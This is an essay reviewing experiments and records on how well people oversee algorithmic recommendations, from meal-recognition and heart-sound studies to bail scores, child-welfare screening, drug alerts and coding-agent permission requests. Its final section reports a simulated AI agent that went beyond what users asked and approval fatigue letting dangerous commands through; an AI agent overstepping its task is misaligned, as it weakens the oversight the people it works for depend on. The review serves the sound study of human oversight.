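The forcing steps more than tripled people's success on meals the AI got wrong. Even with these steps, people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

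Over all the meals, the forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that, on the meals it got right, people were correct 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary displays and 67 per cent with a forcing step. These figures are rough and the difference could be due to chance, but if real, it would explain why the gain on the meals the AI got wrong had so little effect on the overall result.

 

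The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so waiting half a minute did about as well as making one's own choice first. People disliked the steps that helped them, and those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. An office that lets its staff pick the screen they prefer may well end up with a less effective one. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more on the whole task. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the share among the others rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the first step, finding the ingredient.

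In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave the practice of judging first a harder test, using an AI that got worse while people were using it. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although more than a third were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, having been told that the AI was right 96 per cent of the time in validation. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

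Participants' average accuracy was 81 per cent in the first stage, when accepting all of the AI's advice would have given them 90 per cent, and fell to 58 per cent in the last. From the second stage on, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people did unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether anything about it had changed.

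There was no sign that judging first brought the improvement the researchers had predicted. In the last stage, the people who had judged first got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and the scores varied widely, so the gap in that stage could be due to chance.

The people who judged first often had the right answer but then gave some of those answers up. The accuracy of their first classifications held steady through all four stages. In the last stage, the researchers added a further clue by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the drop, because people saw the same mismatched recordings when they made their first classifications.

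Physicians' confidence in those first classifications fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though their accuracy didn't fall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96 per cent figure led physicians to question themselves rather than the AI. If so, their response was fairly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. In 100 cases, she would expect only the AI to be right in 0.96 × 25 = 24 and only herself to be right in 0.04 × 75 = 3. So when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine. Listening to the heart more carefully won't help her much if her mistake comes from believing the figure she was given for the AI.

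The doctor could learn more by counting how often she disagrees with the AI. On the same assumptions, she would expect to disagree in 27 of every 100 cases, or two or three in ten. If the AI is wrong every time, she will disagree with it whenever she is right, seven or eight times in ten. Although a single disagreement is a reason to doubt herself, that many would be a reason to doubt the AI. Few people keep such a count in their heads, but software could keep it for a whole hospital if doctors recorded their own answers first. Judging first may therefore be more useful for collecting evidence about the system than for making each doctor think.

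Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions. The AI in their study failed quickly and completely, but finding a fault that affected one case in twenty would require checking many more cases.

### Giving reasons

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers notice when software recommends something for a bad reason. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using real applications to a global health competition at MIT Solve, a platform that funds ventures with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 of the entries in the first round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

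The model's stated reasons didn't show how it had reached its recommendation. A language model produces a justification, like everything else it writes, by generating likely text, so the justification can be convincing even when the recommendation is bad.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without it. The AI's written reasons made no difference when it recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective criteria. When it recommended failing an entry on a matter of judgement, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were affected as much as everyone else. This pattern makes sense because a screener can check whether an entry has a working prototype, but has nothing to look up when the AI writes that an idea lacks originality.

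More encouragingly, the mouse data showed that screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on objective criteria were also more likely to override it, especially when it gave reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something to check, but people who already disagreed with the AI may just have clicked more.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the extra agreement did any good. In a second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same team reported that both groups with AI outperformed unaided screeners over 3,002 decisions, but that written reasons brought no improvement over bare recommendations. In a later version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and the reasons made screeners reject substantially more entries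 that an independent expert panel thought should advance. In both versions, adding reasons did not improve decisions. The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for quality, since nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment with explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. People relied on the AI somewhat more when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but they were not substantially more accurate, however persuasive the explanation was.

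Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked while they considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them, but they spent less time looking at the plan itself, where they could have checked whether the AI had missed, for example, that a nurse was on leave. They accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident.

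Explanations can also make people more likely to disagree with an AI. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from Texas McCombs, describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI if its explanation highlighted gender rather than task-relevant factors, because they suspected bias. The extra overrides were no more accurate than the others. In signal detection terms, the explanation shifted people's threshold for overriding the AI without improving their sensitivity to its errors.

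Explanations did better in the used-car experiment. Adding them raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Across both displays, Mishra and colleagues estimated that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 per cent, with a margin of error from no effect to 33 per cent. They warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. But explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people corrected errors, whereas the separate verdicts did. Few of these experiments found even a modest gain in accuracy without a measurable drawback.

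Explanations seem most likely to help when checking them is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text either by reading the text or by reading the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so people accepted the answer. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues then used mazes, where following a marked route is much easier than finding one. In hard mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the answer.

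This suggests that a reason should point the reviewer to something she can check quickly. A loan officer who reads "The applicant's finances appear insufficient" can only agree or disagree. If she reads "The payslip on page 3 shows £900 a month and the minimum is £1,200", she can turn to page 3, where she may find that the payslip covers only two weeks.

### Taking options away

A designer can also prevent some mistakes by removing bad options, which increases what Silver called restrictiveness. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten short simulated flights. In each, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds after the alarm, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available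 and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine flights, it left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had a failure to account for.

People with a single available action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. This is surprising, because someone choosing at random would be right half the time with two actions and one time in six with six. The likely explanation is that the AI removed the most unsuitable actions first, and people would have avoided most of those anyway.

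After the crash, people with one action felt less responsible for it than the others did. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood less of what was happening. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. That may be true, but in their experiment removing options didn't measurably improve decisions until only one action was left.

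The success of the one-action group is also weak evidence about human oversight. Those participants could get every scored flight right by clicking the only button they had, so their accuracy reflected the AI's. The AI never removed the correct action in those flights, so participants had no chance to catch it making a mistake. If it had, a participant with one button could at best have refused to press it, which would still have left the drone in danger. Participants rejected every action in about 3 per cent of decisions when one action was available, and in less than 2 per cent when there were more.

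They seem right to feel less responsible. It is more worrying when the organisation disagrees. An employer may keep a person in the process so that somebody will answer for the result, then blame her for the only choice the software allowed.

Restrictions can do more direct damage when people have information the system lacks. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (2011), a sales-forecasting experiment by Paul Goodwin and his colleagues, people received statistical forecasts for products that sometimes had promotions. One version of the software prohibited small changes to the forecasts, because such changes tend to waste effort. The ban made the forecasts less accurate. People made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also made fewer useful ones, and some changes became too large. A forecaster who wanted to add 3 per cent, for example, might have to choose between adding 10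 and adding nothing.

### Guidance that leaves the choice open

Another version of Goodwin's software allowed any change but advised people to adjust the forecasts for promotions and leave the others alone. The advice worked as intended when people followed it, but they often ignored it. Overall, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people without guidance. They also found the advice less acceptable than the ban.

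In Parkes's experiment with the insolvent company, suggested answers brought novices closer to the experts' conclusion. The suggestions were presumably also based on experts' knowledge, so people did well by following them. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether suggestions can pass on expertise, but it doesn't show what novices do with a bad suggestion.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared two kinds of AI advice for physicians choosing treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time when the AI recommended a treatment, but only 42.9 per cent of the time when it listed treatments to avoid, which might be expected to make them think for themselves more. The recommendations were often poor, and a physician who always followed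 them would have chosen the optimal treatment less than a third of the time.

So these physicians must have rejected or improved on a lot of bad advice. Perhaps a definite proposal gave them something specific to challenge, while a list of things to avoid didn't help them decide what to do. Neither group did significantly better than physicians without AI, so the result is a poor argument for buying the software. But it counts against the assumption that vaguer advice keeps people more in control.

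### Training, and choosing what to check

Training has had mixed results, as the experiments with Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan showed. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. People warned in a course have to remember the warning when they make the decision.

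Teaching reviewers where their own system goes wrong would probably help more than warning them about automation bias. A clerk who knows that the software confuses fathers and sons with the same name knows which files to open. Reviewers seem to want this kind of knowledge too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI tended to award undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers collected participants' impressions but didn't measure which approach caught the most errors.

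Having reviewers check only the most doubtful cases helps if enough of the errors are among them. Suppose a reviewer gets 300 cases a day, 30 of them with wrong recommendations. At 90 seconds a case, she catches 40 per cent of the errors, or 12. If she gets only the 60 most doubtful cases, she has seven and a half minutes for each and might catch 80 per cent of the errors among them. She would then catch 16 errors if those cases contain 20, but only about 10, fewer than before, if they contain 12. To match the original 12, the most doubtful fifth of the cases has to contain half of the errors.

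The obvious way to pick those cases is by the system's own confidence. In the experiment with the meals, one of the ordinary displays showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. People did no better with it than with the display that left this out. But they still had to judge every meal, so the comparison tested only whether a warning draws attention to doubtful cases, not whether having more time for them helps.

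A system can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. If the failing heart-sound AI had selected which recordings to send to a physician, and its confidence had stayed high, it would have referred the fewest recordings when it was performing worst. A hospital could guard against this by also sending physicians a random sample of the high-confidence cases and having them judge each one before seeing the system's answer. On the assumptions used earlier, a physician would expect to disagree with a working system in about five of every 20 such cases. If she disagreed in 15, the hospital would have good reason to stop using the system until someone found out why.

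## Records from courts, child protection, public agencies and hospitals

Few organisations test their reviewers on a random sample of cases, but many record what the software recommended and what the person then decided. These records show that how often people overrule the software varies widely. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the computer's classifications, while doctors commonly dismiss more than half of the warnings they get about drugs they prescribe. Neither figure shows whether people judged well. A few studies give better evidence of that, because the researchers were able to work out which recommendations were wrong.

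### Kentucky's judges go back to their habits

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and on what terms. One common term is bail, money the defendant pays and gets back if they return to court. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a computed risk score when making this decision. Judges were normally supposed to release defendants with a low or moderate score without requiring payment, but they could decide otherwise.

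In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. She found that it significantly changed the terms judges set but raised the number of releases only a little, and both changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial also rose. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for trends that differed across the state.

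Someone who evaluated the tool in its first few months would have concluded that judges were following it. State-wide release rates can't show whether the later drift back happened because judges had learned where the score was unreliable or because they had stopped paying attention to it.

Recommendations have had similarly weak effects in other courts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, attribute this largely to wide differences in how far judges comply with them. They cite one study in which the racial gap in detention grew after courts began using a tool. Judges in whiter counties complied more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was black.

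A judge can also cite a score that didn't guide her. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who selectively cited scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. They were under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, and a score can make a harsh decision easier to defend. A court that counts how often its judges mention scores may therefore overestimate the scores' influence.

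### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether judges' overrides improve on the computer's recommendations. They studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest and to release all others, often with conditions such as regular check-ins.

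The judges were free to disagree with the algorithm for any reason, and they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. They disagreed much more often about the riskiest defendants, overriding 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, compared with 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

A lenient judge will override many recommendations to detain simply because she accepts more risk, and more of the people she releases will then commit misconduct, meaning they miss court dates or are arrested again. This does not show how well she predicts who will commit misconduct. To separate leniency from predictive skill, Angelova and her colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge releases 80 per cent, for example, they compare her results with those of releasing the 80 per cent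 who scored lowest. Any difference in misconduct must then come from whom she chose to release.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from differences between judges. The court staffed its bail hearings in shifts, so which judge a defendant got depended largely on chance once the time and place of arrest were taken into account. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants below a certain score, and 14 per cent of those released miss court or get arrested again. Another judge releases 90 per cent of a similar group, and the rate is 15 per cent. If the trend continues, the rate would be 16 per cent for a judge who released all of them. The researchers made this calculation with the real data at many different scores.

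They had to assume that the line continues in roughly the same direction, but the extension was often short, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Different ways of drawing the line gave similar results. Without this assumption, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, because the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

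The researchers estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have identified them by their override rates. They also had similar backgrounds, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

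The better judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of private information. The report on each defendant included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges, whether he had a home, and any concerns noted by the pretrial services officer. To test whether such facts helped, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions using only the data available to the first. The better judges outperformed the second algorithm's imitation of them, so something outside the data was improving their decisions. Other influences were making the weaker judges' decisions worse, since those judges did worse than their imitation.

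The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the officer's warnings. They also overreacted to cases in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. After hearing one, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

In a survey about when they set money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to set money bail. Some of their advantage may therefore come from choosing better release conditions, as well as from predicting better.

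Even with thousands of cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better judges reliably. That makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm and hold the others to it. The court could still teach all of its judges what the better ones look at.

The study also counts only misconduct. That is reasonable in this city, where bail judges must by law consider nothing else. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences. In a court where judges may also consider whether a defendant will lose his job, some of the overrides counted as mistakes here could be good decisions.

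### A trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai and his colleagues could make a more direct comparison because chance determined which cases came with a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which contains three risk scores and an overall recommendation. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

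In early data on nearly 1,900 cases, giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but Imai and his colleagues called the evidence for this only suggestive.

A later study by the same research group, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the PSA didn't improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail. It also found that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

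That is nearly the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. Part of the reason may be that judges in Dane County had more information than the algorithm used, and so had more chance of improving on it. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and defence lawyers said little. In Dane County, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, his family and how long he had lived in the area.

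But the two studies also measure accuracy differently. Angelova and her colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as the judge did. The Dane County analysis used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, so a tool that recommended cash bail too readily would score badly even if it ranked defendants well. A related trial in four Utah counties could help show whether hearings improve judges' decisions. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there made the first decision from files alone, and the researchers could see everything the judge saw. If judges in Utah do worse against the algorithm than judges in Dane County on the same measure, the hearing probably helps.

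### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be taken into care and how likely another call about the child is, then shows the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of being taken into care, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

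The county later discovered that its database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of real information, so the software had calculated some scores from incomplete data. A family with a history of contact with child welfare services, for example, could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for calls up to the end of 2017 and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

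After the tool arrived, workers still sent about 45 per cent of calls for investigation, but they chose different ones. Among cases that qualified for the "mandatory" label under the corrected scores, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers didn't follow the displayed scores blindly, though. They declined to investigate 34 per cent of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 43 per cent of those labelled so by mistake, even though they needed approval each time. They were better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose real score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the label about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

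The workers had also heard what the caller said, and they could open the county records that the software used, which included earlier child welfare cases and criminal history. The fault left those records intact, so a worker who opened them could find the history that the software had missed, an opportunity that the reviewer with 100 undated files did not have.

The workers may still never have realised that any particular score was wrong. A worker who finds four earlier reports about a family in the records will probably want an investigation whether the screen shows a 5 or an 18. That alone would make her decisions match the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. This would still count as effective control, because the wrong score didn't determine the outcome, but it wouldn't show that she can spot a faulty score by looking at it.

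Another reason for caution is that many of the errors were small, and scoring a family 18 instead of 17 is hardly a serious mistake. Workers also didn't respond much to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The study treats the corrected score as the right answer, although the model itself can be wrong about a family. The outcomes after the calls are mildly encouraging, as the share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63 per cent before the tool to 56 per cent afterwards. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* presents this as a sign that workers were choosing cases more precisely, but comparing two periods can't show how much of the change came from the tool and how much from the workers' corrections.

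Two later studies asked workers about the software. Anna Kawakami and her colleagues observed and interviewed hotline staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Workers said they relied on details of the call that the software couldn't use, and on their own ideas about what it got wrong. They knew it predicted long-term events, while they were mainly concerned with whether a child was safe now. They had little information about how it worked, so they pieced together theories from the scores they saw. They also felt pressure from the organisation about how they used it.

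Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) combined interviews with county records in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of cases investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the difference was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. The smaller gap shows that they were changing who got investigated, but it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

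De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced inconsistent recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. Reviewers can evidently be good at catching errors in one direction and poor at catching them in the other.

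### Fewer than one in a hundred

Most agencies have no corrected scores to compare with their decisions, and some have very few overrides. In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. People in the third profile, considered the furthest from finding work, had few options. A clerk asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers, and the software calculated the profile. The profile was officially only advice, so the clerk could change it.

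Clerks in Poland overrode the computer's recommendation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Explanations for the low rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against part of the legal basis.

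A short questionnaire about something as complicated as why a person is out of work is unlikely to produce the right profile more than 99 per cent of the time, so the figure suggests that clerks leave some wrong profiles unchanged. However, the number of changes may understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who thinks a woman belongs in a different profile can record a vague answer in the way that puts her there, and the system will then register no override.

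Spain's police use a system called VioGén to protect people who have reported violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines what protection the police provide. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. In its 2022 audit, the research group Eticas reported that officers kept the computed level in about 95 per cent of cases.

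This rule formally lets officers raise the computed level but not lower it. That makes sense if the greatest danger is that a careless officer dismisses a frightened woman's report, since he can't reduce her protection below that level. But the rule doesn't help when the score is too low and the officer doesn't notice. He may have good evidence that the form lacks, such as a woman answering "no" to a question about threats while her hands shake and she keeps checking her phone. That would be a reason to raise the level.

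It is hard to say whether officers should have raised more than 5 per cent of the scores. If the police guard a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked. Cases in which an attack follows a low score are easier to recognise, but they are a small and unusual part of the total.

Governments often require a person to make the final decision without finding out whether this helps. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that most research suggests people can't do so reliably, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable while leaving low-level staff to take the blame. He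 wants agencies to publish evidence, before they use an algorithm, that their form of oversight works.

The Allegheny County case is evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim, because workers there limited the effects of a faulty system. But the county learned this only because outside researchers could compare the displayed scores with corrected ones, which supports Green's view that an agency should have to check.

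### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital doctors often override computer recommendations. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn her that the patient has an allergy, that two drugs interact or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. These alerts are recommendations to change or cancel the order. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them.

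In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and her colleagues examined whether doctors were justified in overriding alerts. Doctors had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers judged 53 per cent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The proportion judged appropriate differed greatly between two types of alert.

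| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. For every 100 allergy alerts, they made about 71 appropriate overrides and 6 inappropriate ones. For every 100 kidney alerts, they made about 9 appropriate overrides and 69 inappropriate ones. A manager who looked only at the override rates would have missed this difference.

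Information that the doctor has and the software lacks probably explains much of the difference. An allergy entry may be out of date or record an upset stomach rather than a true allergy, and the doctor can ask the patient whether he has taken the drug before. But she has only a general impression of how well his kidneys work, while the software has a laboratory result, so her reasons for disagreeing are much weaker.

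Nanji and colleagues (2018) later found a higher override rate in hospital wards, 73 per cent, and judged about 60 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Doctors who override a well-established guideline don't always know better. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because doctors know when an exception is sensible.

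The number of alerts affects how doctors respond. Jessica Ancker and her colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no effect of workload as such, and clinicians didn't gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. So a useless alert may not only waste a few seconds but also make the doctor less likely to accept a useful one that appears beside it.

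A doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them is no better at telling when the computer is right than a clerk who approves recommendations without reading them, though she may seem more independent. Suppose the doctor gets 1,000 alerts, of which 100 concern a real danger, and dismisses 950 unread. On average, she will dismiss 95 of the 100 dangers. If the clerk gets 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and accepts 950 unread, he will on average accept 95 of the errors. Both have a *d′* of zero because their responses are unrelated to whether the computer is right.

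The doctor had already chosen a drug when the alert appeared, so dismissing it leaves her own decision in place, whereas a clerk who accepts a recommendation lets the software decide the claim. The doctor therefore has more control over the prescription than the clerk has over the claim. But the hospital bought the alerts to catch her mistakes, and they catch almost none if she dismisses them without reading. Her high override rate shows that the software doesn't control her, not that she considered its advice.

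A hospital can make alerts harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and his colleagues tested this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that can make its effects dangerously strong. In one group, the software almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the two together. These doctors dropped the order in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 13.5 per cent in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for a treatment they needed. The restriction prevented many risky orders and also some justified exceptions, which are one reason to involve a doctor.

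### Permission for an AI agent

Programmers now face a similar stream of requests from AI coding agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files on the user's computer. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users click "approve" a lot and eventually stop paying close attention.

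In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. As Anthropic points out, most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that users are careless.

According to the software site Hyrax's account of the change, testers who had to judge dangerous commands caught 143 out of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic classifier that now makes most of these decisions blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

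These figures need independent confirmation because they come second-hand and Anthropic used its data to argue for a feature it sells. The decline over a session is still plausible and resembles the effect of repeated alerts on doctors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked it to do. When the software prompted them about each action, they blocked about 60 per cent of those that went too far, approving 96 of 238. But the study was short, each person saw only seven such actions, and participants had no work of their own to finish. An action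 that went beyond the task may also have been easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code.

A second group in the experiment wrote rules in advance about which actions the agent could take. This stopped less of the overreach than asking about each action. Participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the rules sent to them for a decision. This figure isn't fairly comparable with the 40 per cent in the first group, because the rules determined which actions participants saw, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer requests automatically bring closer attention.

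Users seem to read some requests much more carefully than others. According to Hyrax, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read the plans and click through the individual requests. That is probably right, but a plan is also easier to reject for reasons of taste, and it arrives before anyone has put time into the work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on the task's importance, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

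### Why the rates differ

The override rates in these records range from less than 1 to more than 50 per cent. Much of the variation results from whether accepting or overriding a recommendation takes less effort.

| Setting | Recommendations overridden | Response that takes less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Job-centre profiles in Poland | Under 1% | Accept |
| Claude Code permission requests | 3% | Accept |
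| Police risk levels in Spain | About 5% | Accept |
| Bail recommendations, mid-Atlantic city | 18% | Little difference |
| "Mandatory" labels, Allegheny County | 34% | Accept |
| Drug alerts for outpatients | 53% | Override |

A doctor can usually dismiss an alert with a click or two, while accepting it means finding another drug. A programmer can approve a command with one key, but if she refuses it, the agent stops and she has to explain what she wants instead. Both usually take the quicker option. Beck and colleagues found the same pattern among online workers, who accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant supplying the right one.

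Officials may also accept a recommendation to avoid blame. A Polish clerk who changed a profile took responsibility for the result, but could point to the computer if she left it alone. Bail judges can have a similar reason to agree, since a judge who releases someone on the computer's advice has some protection from blame if the defendant commits a violent crime. When judges received recommendations in only some cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. A recommendation can therefore change a judge's decision even if it adds no new information about the defendant.

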